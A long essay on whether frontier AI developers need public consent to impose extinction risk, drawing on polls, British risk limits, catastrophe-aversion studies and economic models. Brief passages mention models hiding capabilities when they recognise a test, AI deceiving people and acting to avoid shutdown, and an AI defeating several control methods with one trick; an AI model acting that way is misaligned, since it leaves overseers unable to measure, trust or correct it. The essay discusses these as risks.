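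If Ball is right that the risk is negligible, the question of consent to extinction hardly arises, because actions with a negligible risk of extinction, such as dropping a pencil, don't need the public's permission. People could still object to losing their jobs or privacy, but those objections resemble the ones about cars and coal and would need a different argument.

Someone therefore has to show that the risk is negligible, and Häggström thinks this burden falls on the developers. They mostly offer tests, run before a model is released, of whether it can break into computers, help make weapons or operate on its own. Häggström gives two reasons why these tests can't show that the risk is negligible in the way cosmic rays did for the colliders. First, no finite set of tests covers all the situations that will arise once millions of people use a model. Second, a model that recognises a test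 may hide what it can do, so the testers have to trust it not to.

Häggström finds an example in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The company judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without help, said that the risks needed further research, and released it. Häggström thinks this is eerily like the closing lines of the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since a model too weak to do harm is safe whatever its goals, and ability tests are reasonable evidence that a model is that weak. These tests become less useful as models improve, even as the need for them grows.

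### An experiment on eight billion people

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes the development of superintelligence as an experiment on eight billion people, none of whom agreed to take part. He adds that they could not give informed consent even if asked, because nobody can explain or predict what such a system would do, so they would not know what they were agreeing to.

The second claim goes too far, because a person can knowingly accept an unknown danger. The first volunteers to take a new drug don't know what it will do to them, but they can still consent if the researchers admit how little they know. A person who accepts the danger from AI, however, would be accepting it for her neighbours too. If Yampolskiy's rule requires all eight billion people to consent, it gives each of them a veto, and it has the problems that made Häggström give up on individual consent for projects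 of this size.

Häggström still thinks the companies owe the public a democratic decision. His second reason is that even if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, he expects their plans to cause havoc in the labour market and change every part of society, and he calls it an injustice to do that without clear approval. This argument is weaker than the one from extinction. Electricity and cars also put people out of work and changed how everyone lived, and no electorate approved those changes beforehand. If every great upheaval needed a vote, the objection that the test proves too much would be hard to answer. Häggström needs the danger of extinction to distinguish AI from those cases.

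One common reply from companies is that people consent by using the products. But a person can want some kinds of AI and not others. Sigal Samuel, for example, is enthusiastic about AI built for particular tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and sees no inconsistency in also opposing general AI that surpasses people.

The other reply is that the public knows too little to tell inventors what to do. People would supposedly have asked for faster horses if carmakers had consulted them. Samuel answers that voters needn't settle how to test a model, but they can say what they want policy to achieve and whether some kinds of AI should exist at all. Samuel points out that governments made treaties on nuclear and biological weapons without expecting citizens to understand the physics or the microbiology.

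Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and scored them on how well they knew what current AI can do. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Among high scorers, 79 percent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to be what makes people worry, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid a shutdown. Someone who had read alarming news about AI would score well and also be alarmed. People who work in AI were among the most willing to support development without restrictions, with 52 percent in favour.

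### Spending two percent more than once

Someone who thinks the risk isn't negligible might still consider some of it worth taking. Aaronson calls his own limit his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge. It is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he said it might be as high as 0.02. Readers often confuse this with his estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, which happens to be about the same number.

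Häggström treats the parameter more broadly, as the extinction risk below which Aaronson sees no good enough reason to halt AI development. Häggström won't name his own limit, but says it is far above one in 10^30 and far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

A limit of 2 percent is very high compared with the earlier cases. It is more than six thousand times the three in a million that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb, and with eight billion people alive, it allows 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson might answer that he also expects AI to prevent some catastrophes, and that vaccines were an acceptable risk because they gave greater protection in return. But doctors could show parents the odds of both harm and benefit, while Aaronson is guessing at both and jokes about how he arrived at one of his guesses.

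Häggström mainly worries that companies will apply such a limit again to every product. If 2 percent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, the next Claude and the next Gemini. If each release carried a separate 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98^*n*. That chance would be about 82 percent after ten releases and would fall below half, to about 49 percent, after 35.

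The risks from successive models may not be independent, as Joseph Nye objected about nuclear war. If a model has done no harm for a year, a rival's nearly identical model probably adds little danger. But that safe year is weaker evidence about a new model that is more capable. A sensible limit has to cover the whole series of releases. Anyone who accepts a total risk of 2 percent and expects 35 releases of equal risk can allow each only about 0.06 percent. No company can work out its own share without knowing what its competitors will do, so somebody has to divide the total among them.

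A more basic problem with using the parameter to justify a company's decision is that one person can't set it for everybody else, partly because it is, as Häggström rightly says, a matter of individual judgement. If Aaronson were the only person at risk, he would be free to accept 2 percent. But somebody who cares less about humanity's greatest questions, or who has young children, might accept only a thousandth of that risk, or none.

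### What Americans have told pollsters

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before Coxon resigned. In the poll, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue. Only about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, hardly more than among voters in general.

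It is probably too harsh to say these voters don't care. A voter who can't pay the rent may put prices and housing first and still care whether her children survive. Others may see no candidate who would do anything about it, or may say "likely" to a pollster without really expecting it to happen. The poll doesn't distinguish between these groups.

After Coxon's posts, Politico commissioned an online poll of 2,064 adults, which ran from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Forty-eight percent said that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Support for a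 pause was higher among 2024 Kamala Harris voters (58 percent) than among Trump voters (44 percent).

In June, 27 percent of respondents said extinction was likely, and in September, 63 percent said there was at least a moderate risk of it. Because the questions differed, these figures do not show that belief in extinction jumped over the summer. Someone who thinks, as Hubinger does, that the chance is a little over 10 percent could honestly say no to the first question and yes to the second. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race.

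Two series that kept their subject fairly constant give a better idea of what changed. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asks Americans to list three things that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The share who listed AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent by December 2025 and 34 percent in the group's next survey, in 2026. The trend is more informative than any one figure, because the sample is only 300 people and some don't take the question seriously. By contrast, opinion about the pace of AI hardly moved in 2026. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63 percent held that view in a February survey of 5,119 adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports 64 percent in an October AP-NORC poll.

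Most people seem to want something between halting AI development and letting it continue as it is. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 30 percent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. A CBS News poll that month also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that delayed progress, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the people who run those companies. Asked to choose, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33 percent more about AI agents acting on their own, so even a large majority for regulation isn't necessarily a judgment about extinction risk.

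In late September, the firm Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

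### Why a poll is not consent

Even if these polls had gone the other way, an AI company would have been wrong to cite them as permission. A person consents by doing something that she means as permission, such as signing a form before an operation. A voter who tells a pollster that she likes the idea of superintelligence hasn't authorised anybody to do anything, and people who weren't polled haven't even been asked. Nearly all of the polling here covers only Americans, who are about one in twenty-four of the people at risk.

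Answering a pollster also commits people to nothing. In Cincinnati, far fewer people voted for the speed governor than had reportedly signed the petitions for it. Support for an AI pause might shrink in the same way once voters heard about its downsides, including the deaths that delaying medical research might cause, or it might grow. A vote would at least make people decide and live with the result.

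By the same reasoning, a poll isn't a binding refusal, so the 58 percent who oppose superintelligence have not vetoed it. But under Hansson's default right, the companies have to justify the risk, so the critics don't have to prove that the public said no. The polls help the critics mainly by making it hard for a company to claim that people would agree if asked, or that their silence means approval.

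Elections come closer to consent. In 2025 Häggström saw no campaign in which AI risk was central. By the midterm elections of November 2026 it was at least a live issue, and the Democrats who won back control of Congress talked about the need to regulate AI. But each voter had to express a view on AI, prices, immigration, foreign policy and everything else through one choice of candidate. Congress had passed no law regulating the technology by then, so companies could not point to any decision of the legislature as approval, only to the general freedom to do what the law doesn't forbid. New York's lighting companies had more explicit approval, since the city had expressly allowed their wires.

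### Attempts to make the companies ask

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Lifting the ban would therefore require both evidence of safety and collective consent. This is a stricter test than the German constitutional court applied to the collider, where evidence alone was enough.

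Häggström's point about upheaval is probably the best reason for requiring the second condition even if scientists have already agreed that superintelligence is safe. A superintelligence that never harmed anybody could still leave people with little say over their own affairs, and they may reasonably want to decide on that for themselves. The statement doesn't specify how much support counts as strong, or whose. The condition was far from met in the institute's own survey, in which only 16 percent of American adults thought companies should develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible, while 64 percent thought that nobody should build it until somebody had confirmed it could be controlled, or that nobody should build it at all.

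Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence in the United States. If Congress passed it, Congress would be refusing the risk on the country's behalf, which no poll or open letter has the authority to do. The ban would bind only companies in the United States, so people elsewhere would benefit from it without having had a say, and would still be exposed to whatever other governments allowed.

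On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. They are suing under California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of property such as computer systems.

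The people who sued over the Large Hadron Collider lost partly because a speculative fear of future harm didn't give them the right to sue. The nonprofits have a stronger basis for suing because they can point to cyberattacks that AI systems have already carried out, and they say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the harm. But because much of their case concerns damage that has already happened, a judge could rule for them without deciding anything about extinction. The legal claim also doesn't depend on consent, since a company could endanger public health even if it had won a referendum.

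The nonprofits also assert in the complaint that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. This is historically doubtful, since car manufacturers blamed pedestrians for decades while deaths rose, and coal plants ran without filters long after their owners could have fitted them. The nonprofits would do better to say that those industries should not have been allowed to do so either.

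Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI all called in 2026 for slowing the development of advanced AI. A slower pace might well make everyone safer, and a public that mostly wants AI to slow down might welcome it. But a company that sets its own pace can change its mind without asking anyone, and so can companies that agree to slow down together, unless someone outside can enforce the agreement. To give the public a say, a proposal would have to let people outside the industry refuse the next step, and the companies would have to accept their decision.

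In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. Truthdig quotes him as explaining that if he weren't involved he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

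## What sets extinction-level risk apart

A New Yorker walking under the lighting wires in 1888 could have asked the question Altman imagined asking, because a few companies were also deciding what happened to him without consulting him. If AI companies owe people more than the lighting companies did, it must be because the risks differ in some way that matters.

The table compares the cases on eight features. The figure for electricity comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy document from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The figure for AI assumes a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years, roughly Evan Hubinger's estimate.

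| | Electricity | Cars | Vaccines | Fossil fuels | Nuclear deterrence | Trinity and colliders | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly risk per person** | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 7,000 | Tiny (oral polio vaccine: 1 in 2.7 million per dose) | At least 1 in 7,000 | Disputed | Practically nil for colliders | Disputed; 1 in 100 if the estimate is right |
| **Independent or common cause** | Independent | Mostly independent | Mostly independent | Smoke independent, warming shared | Common cause | Common cause | Common cause |
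| **Reciprocity** | Among users | Among drivers | Partial, through infection | Weak; none with future people | Between rivals only | None | Among developers only |
| **Benefit to those exposed** | Nearly everyone | Most people, unevenly | Each child | Very uneven | Disputed | Indirect | Some now, much more promised |
| **Compensation** | Possible | Possible | Public fund | Difficult | Mostly impossible | Impossible | Impossible after extinction |
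| **Opting out** | Hard for bystanders | Partly | Often | Hardly | No | No | No |
| **Learning from failure** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for smoke, slowly for warming | From near misses | Not from the feared accident | From smaller failures |
| **Future generations** | Benefit | Mostly benefit | Benefit | Inherit the warming | Survivors likely | None would exist | None would exist |

The AI column looks most like the one for Trinity and the colliders. In both, a single accident would kill everyone, and no one could opt out beforehand or be compensated afterwards. They differ most in the top row, because the collider physicists could show that the risk was practically nil.

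### Seventy times the risk of the road

WHO counted 1.16 million road deaths in 2025, or about one person in 7,000. Hubinger's estimate implies a yearly risk of 1 percent, which is about seventy times higher.

A risk of 1 percent a year is far more than regulators usually allow. It is a hundred times HSE's guideline limit for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", which is a yearly chance of death of one in 10,000. It is ten times the limit for workers, who get paid and can leave. HSE would normally rule out an activity above the limit however large its benefits, though it treats these numbers as guidelines and says most industries do much better. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists a Dutch limit of one in a million for new facilities.

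All of this applies even if people die separately. An AI that killed a random 1 percent of the world's population every year, 80 million people in separate accidents, would roughly double a person's yearly chance of dying from any cause, which HSE puts at about one in a hundred, averaged over a lifetime. Anyone could object to that without a theory about extinction. At Hubinger's estimate, then, frontier AI already fails the standards that apply to a chemical works.

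This argument gets weaker as the estimate of the risk falls. The British limit would allow an extinction risk from AI of about 0.1 percent over ten years. Scott Aaronson's estimate of 2 percent, spread over a century, would be one in 5,000 a year, still twice the limit. But someone who puts the risk at 0.05 percent for the next decade thinks that AI is within the limit. If that person is still right to object to AI companies taking the risk, the reason must be something about extinction itself.

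### A machine as deadly as traffic

Suppose a machine could replace the world's roads. It would do everything roads do without any crashes, but each year it would have a one-in-7,000 chance of killing everybody. Switching to it would leave the average person's chance of dying this year unchanged.

At today's rate, road crashes would kill about 116 million people over the next century. The machine has a 1.4 percent chance of killing everybody in that time and otherwise kills nobody, so the expected number of deaths is about the same. It would probably save those 116 million lives, and it would spread the danger more fairly, since nearly all road deaths now happen in poorer countries. I suspect most people would still refuse the machine.

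 Any good reason they have for refusing must concern what is special about extinction, because everything else is equal.

### Two people and one coin

One possible difference is that it is worse for people to die together than separately. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) isolates this factor with an example in which one coin toss decides whether Maria and Tom live or die. In the first case, both die on heads and both live on tails. In the second, Maria dies on heads and Tom dies on tails. Each person has a 50 percent chance of dying in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is one.

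A utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being sees no difference, and neither does anyone who looks only at each person's prospects, as ex ante contractualists do. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes would prefer the shared fate, because neither person ends up worse off than the other.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a similar example in 1968. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Each has a one-in-four chance of dying however they divide themselves up. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together.

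But suppose Maria and Tom have a baby. Many parents would then prefer opposite fates, so that one of them is sure to survive to raise the child. The American president and vice president travel separately for much the same reason. If each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, flying together gives a one-in-a-million chance of losing both leaders, while flying separately cuts that to one in a trillion. Flying separately also nearly doubles the chance of losing at least one of them, but a country can cope more easily with losing one leader than with losing both.

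So dying together is not worse in itself. It is worse when something important depends on there being a survivor.

### Keeney's conflict

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that giving extra weight to large disasters can conflict with spreading risk equally. Rheinberger and Treich describe an experiment in which a health officer has enough serum to give 100 islanders a small dose each, leaving each with an independent 10 percent chance of dying. The officer can instead give double doses to 50 of them, who then face a 5 percent chance, and nothing to the other 50, who face 15 percent. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases. Of the 53 participants, 52 chose equal doses. However, equal doses make an unusually high death toll slightly more likely.

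The mathematics is easier to follow with two people. Suppose Maria and Tom face independent risks that add up to *s*. Let *q* be the chance that both die, which is one risk multiplied by the other. The chance that exactly one dies is then *s* − 2*q*. If *b*₁ is how bad one death is and *b*₂ is how bad two deaths are, the expected badness is

(*s* − 2*q*)*b*₁ + *q* *b*₂ = *s* *b*₁ + *q*(*b*₂ − 2*b*₁).

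Making the risks more equal raises *q*. For example, changing the risks from 90 percent and 10 percent to 50 percent each raises *q* from 0.09 to 0.25. Equalising the risks is therefore an improvement only if *b*₂ is less than twice *b*₁. But giving extra weight to large disasters means that *b*₂ is more than twice *b*₁, so nobody can consistently favour equalising the risks and also give large disasters extra weight.

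Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) proves that any rule that ranks risks by the number of deaths and favours spreading risk equally must also favour gambling on a larger death toll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the usual method of maximising expected utility because it allows neither extra caution about large disasters nor extra fairness to individuals. Keeney's result means that scoring the death toll differently can't provide both. Fishburn's *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984) examines six principles of fairness for two people in danger and works out which are compatible.

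Keeney's result is less of a problem for opponents of extinction risk than it may seem. It assumes that people's risks are independent, which extinction risks are not, and an extinction risk is already as equal as a risk can be. Replacing Maria and Tom's shared fate with opposite fates removes the chance that both die but leaves each with a 50 percent chance of dying. A rule can also include fairness separately from the death toll, as *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* does. But the result shows that the principle "big disasters are worse" is contestable and needs a defence.

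Surveys don't provide a reason to treat many deaths at once as worse than the same number of separate deaths. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* did find an aversion to catastrophe. According to Rheinberger and Treich's review, 100 of its 118 participants would rather sacrifice one unidentified person than give each of 100 people an independent one-in-100 chance of dying. But when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble. In a study of the London Underground, 67 percent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and only 20 percent thought the opposite. Most of the studies in the review also point away from an aversion to catastrophe.

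They are poor evidence about extinction, though, since most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. London is still there after a train crash that kills 30 people, and people who don't mind those deaths coming at once may mind very much if nobody survives.

The imaginary machine would make a family of four less likely to lose anyone in a given year, but far more likely to all die. If each person had an independent one-in-7,000 chance of dying on the road that year, the chance of at least one death would be about one in 1,750. The chance of all four dying would be about one in 2.4 quadrillion, although it is higher for real families because they often share a car. With the machine, both chances would be one in 7,000.

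Some people would welcome that exchange, and others would find it horrifying because they care most that their children outlive them. Neither preference seems unreasonable, which is a good reason to ask people before exposing them to a common-cause risk, even if it gives each of them the same chance of death as a risk they already accept.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Another candidate is irreversibility. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, so the relevant question is what other people can do afterwards.

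People can learn from road accidents. Before air bags became common around 1990, safety engineers had tested them on dummies of many sizes, including ones that represented infants and pregnant women. The air bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers reduced the injuries by studying real accidents. WHO found that the worldwide rate of road deaths fell by 21 percent between 2011 and 2025, even though the number of vehicles grew by more than a billion. If the rate kept falling at that pace and the population stayed the same, road accidents would kill about 56 million people over the next century, compared with 116 million at the current rate.

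If the machine killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the accident and make the machine safer. People might learn from near misses or smaller failures, but a machine that either works perfectly or kills everybody wouldn't produce any. So a machine that is exactly as dangerous as traffic this year is probably more dangerous in the long run, because people can study crashes to make traffic safer.

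People can learn from crashes and make roads safer, which is an important difference, but a careful estimate could account for it. If we halved the machine's yearly risk, it and the improving roads would have about the same expected death toll over the century, and this difference would no longer count against the machine.

An estimate can't capture how extinction affects collective consent. After Cincinnati rejected the speed governor, supporters of the device could still campaign for another vote, or for slower streets near schools. Outvoted minorities have reason to accept a majority's decision partly because they may persuade it to change its mind. That chance came too late for a child whom a speeding car had already killed, but it did protect other children. If a majority approves the machine and the machine fails, nobody can reverse the decision, and the people who voted against it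 have no further chance to persuade the majority.

HSE gives some weight to this by asking for stricter precautions when a danger is uncertain and the harm might be irreversible or affect future generations.

### Nobody to pay

Extinction would leave no one to compensate, but this is a weaker candidate for what sets it apart, since people killed on the road can't be compensated either. Their children might receive some money, but after an extinction there would be no surviving children who needed it.

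Extinction-level risk changes the incentives of whoever imposes it. A carmaker has a reason to fix faulty brakes because it can expect lawsuits if they fail. An AI company that killed everyone would never face a lawsuit. This problem begins well below extinction, since a company that went bankrupt after killing a million people would also escape paying for most of the harm.

A company could pay people in advance for the risk it imposes on them. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued preventing one death at about £1 million, while stressing that this is neither the value of a person's life nor fair compensation for losing it. At that rate, an annual risk of one in 7,000 comes to about £143 a year per person. An annual risk of 1 percent comes to £10,000 per person, or £80 trillion a year for eight billion people. No company could pay that, but the sum is large because each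 person's risk is high. It would be just as large if the 80 million expected deaths a year happened separately instead of coming from a single event that could kill everyone.

### The last one percent

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

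Derek Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war. He can't have been counting only the dead. With eight billion people alive, the 99 percent war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add another 80 million deaths. But 80 million survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might live for millions of years. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people could be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a steady population and lifetimes of 100 years.

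If those lives count, the machine is far worse than the roads. A one-in-7,000 chance of losing 500 trillion future people is an expected loss of about 71 billion lives a year, roughly 60,000 times the number who die in traffic. Economic estimates usually leave out future people. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the American judge Richard Posner valued preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, but he counted only the people it would kill.

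The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can't count the unborn in this way. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two, because contractualists weigh only the complaints people have on their own behalf, and someone who never exists has none. On this view, killing the last 80 million people would be as terrible as killing any other 80 million, and the loss of future generations would not make it worse.

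In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and to Johann Frick, who had reached a similar conclusion. They argue that people who might never exist could still have claims on us, which would let a contractualist object to the loss of future generations. But then a couple who decide not to have a child would seem to wrong the child they could have had.

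The two views differ most clearly over a case in which everyone freely decides not to have children, nobody dies early and nobody minds. Finneron-Burns would find nothing wrong with this, whereas the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. Even if Sidgwick is right, the wrong would not lie in a lack of consent, because every living person has agreed.

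The loss of future generations is therefore a separate objection from the lack of consent. If Parfit is right, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive wouldn't give anyone permission to risk humanity's future. Someone who objects to AI for this reason doesn't need the consent test, and can't strengthen that test by adding trillions of future people whom nobody could ask. The objection also has its own version of the paralysis problem. With 500 trillion lives at stake, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 500,000 lives, so it would be hard to justify almost anything that carried such a chance.

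People alive today also have a stake in what happens after they die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler points out that much of what people value depends on others carrying it on. A scientist may spend her career on a treatment that will take fifty years to develop, and a grandfather may plant trees that he won't live to see fully grown. If either of them died in a car crash, other people could still finish the research or enjoy the trees. Extinction would kill them and leave no one to do so.

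People who exist now, and could be asked for their consent, have a stake in the future that seems to give them a reasonable objection to extinction beyond their objection to being killed. This seems true even if extinction came without warning and left nobody to feel the loss. Similarly, a lawyer who steals the money a woman has saved for her children wrongs her even if she dies before finding out.

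### Is extinction only a very large accident?

A sceptic can argue that all these differences are matters of degree. A flood that drowns a remote village may leave no relatives to compensate and nobody to carry on its customs. The spread of farming ended whole cultures, as the forum post about AI and electricity pointed out. Extinction would be much larger than either, but the expected number of deaths already reflects its size, so treating size as a special feature would count it twice.

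British regulators came to a similar view about industrial accidents. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, noted that research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, and told inspectors of major chemical sites to go by expected deaths instead.

Even so, extinction risk is hard to permit even if we treat extinction as just a very large accident. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at one industrial site intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. The guidance for inspectors scales this limit in proportion, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times less likely. For an accident that kills eight billion people, the limit would be one in 800 billion a year. HSE never meant its rule to cover accidents that large, and a technology that serves the whole world may justify a higher limit than one chemical works. But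 even if the limit for an AI company were a million times higher, a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction would exceed it by a factor of 8,000.

The sceptic is right that nobody needs permission to impose a vanishingly small risk of extinction. HSE says that some consequences may be "too extreme, however small the likelihood", but regulators who took this literally would have to ban anything that somebody could imagine ending the world. Steigleder more sensibly counts something as a risk only if the harm is a "real or realistic possibility". As far as anyone can tell, the colliders posed no risk in that sense.

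A company that relies on this exemption has to show that its own risk is that small, and it can't do so just by adding safeguards. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a factory with three safety valves, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. The chance of all three failing is one in a billion only if they fail independently, and a single fire could destroy them all. Three methods of controlling an AI could also fail together if the system were clever enough to get around one of them and the same trick worked on the others.

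The sceptic's claim about degree also holds for several rows of the table. People can't opt out of breathing smoke, and a bankrupt company can't compensate its victims, so neither problem is unique to extinction. But only extinction leaves nobody to hold anyone responsible or prevent a repeat. After the village floods, people elsewhere can hold an inquiry, punish whoever built the dam badly and refuse to allow another. Survivors could do the same after a disaster that killed half the world, and perhaps even after one that killed 99 percent of it.

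Much of the public's approval of electricity and cars could come after people had seen their effects. Sigal Samuel's concession about the great inventions was easy to accept because the public could still reject them at that point. If a machine might kill everyone, people can change their minds only before it does, and those it kills never get to judge the result, so approval has to come beforehand to count.

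## Consent rules applied to every case

Consent to an extinction-level risk has to come beforehand, but requiring everyone's consent beforehand to every risk would bring back the paralysis problem. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on what the rule requires. Here are five possible rules.

1. Individual veto: nobody may expose people to a risk of death unless each of them has agreed.
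2. Hypothetical consent: nobody may do so unless each person exposed would agree if they were informed and reasonable.
3. Collective consent: nobody may do so unless the people exposed have approved it as a group, through a fair vote or a body that represents them.
4. Threshold rule: collective consent is necessary only if the activity has more than a one-in-a-million chance, over its whole life, of causing a single event that kills at least a billion people. (These numbers are only an illustration.)
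5. Cost-benefit rule: an activity is permissible if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, whether or not anyone has agreed to it.

| | Individual veto | Hypothetical consent | Collective consent | Threshold rule | Cost-benefit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Electricity** | Forbidden | Allowed, with sound wires | Allowed after local approval | No vote needed | Allowed |
| **Cars** | Forbidden | Allowed, perhaps at lower speeds | Allowed after national approval | No vote needed | Allowed |
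| **Vaccines** | Forbidden for babies, and for vaccines that spread | Allowed | Allowed after national approval | No vote needed | Allowed |
| **Fossil fuels** | Forbidden | Doubtful for people who gain little | Needs worldwide approval because of warming | No vote needed | Allowed in 1900, doubtful for unfiltered plants in 2000 |
| **Nuclear deterrence** | Forbidden | Disputed | Forbidden, apart from the partial approval in the 1968 treaty | Same as collective consent | Disputed |
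| **Trinity** | Forbidden | Disputed | Forbidden | Forbidden, on the odds Compton reportedly gave | Disputed |
| **Colliders** | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden without votes outside the member states | No vote needed for the LHC | Allowed |
| **Frontier AI** | Forbidden | Depends on the risk and on what people value | Forbidden for now | Forbidden for now, unless the risk is below the threshold | Depends on the estimates |

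Only the individual veto would prohibit electricity and vaccination outright. Collective consent would have delayed the first cars and power lines until a public body approved them, which is a real but bearable drawback. Its result is worse for the Large Hadron Collider, which it forbids because there was no worldwide vote, even though the danger was negligible.

The threshold rule avoids that mistake, but it doesn't cover coal smoke, which kills millions of people but not all at once. Anyone who adopts the rule needs another one for ordinary dangers, such as Hansson's default right. They also need to specify who must prove that a risk is below the threshold. Physicists' published upper limits on the risk from the Brookhaven collider fell on both sides of that threshold. And they have to count the whole race to build superintelligence as the "activity", rather than each model.

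### What a reasonable person would accept

Hypothetical consent clearly permits electricity and most vaccines, because almost any reasonable person would accept them. Whether it permits AI depends heavily on which reasonable person we imagine.

In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the economist Charles Jones, people have to decide how long to keep using AI. It makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everybody.

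An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years' consumption. If another year of AI brings a gain worth 10 percent of consumption and a 1 percent chance of losing everything, the gain is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, since 1 percent of ten is 10 percent of one. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so eventually they should stop taking the risk.

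When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to a person each time their consumption doubles. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that people should stop using the AI after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer. Their chance of surviving that long is *e*^(−0.01 × 40), or about 67 percent, so they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

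If an extra dollar instead becomes worth a quarter as much with each doubling, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If it becomes worth an eighth as much, they should stop after about two and a half years and a 2 percent risk. If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, none of them should start, because a year of life is already worth too much. Jones says he made up these yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

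In his second model, people either take or refuse a single risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the largest chance of extinction people should accept for each of three possible rewards.

| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and lifespans of 200 years |
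|---|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

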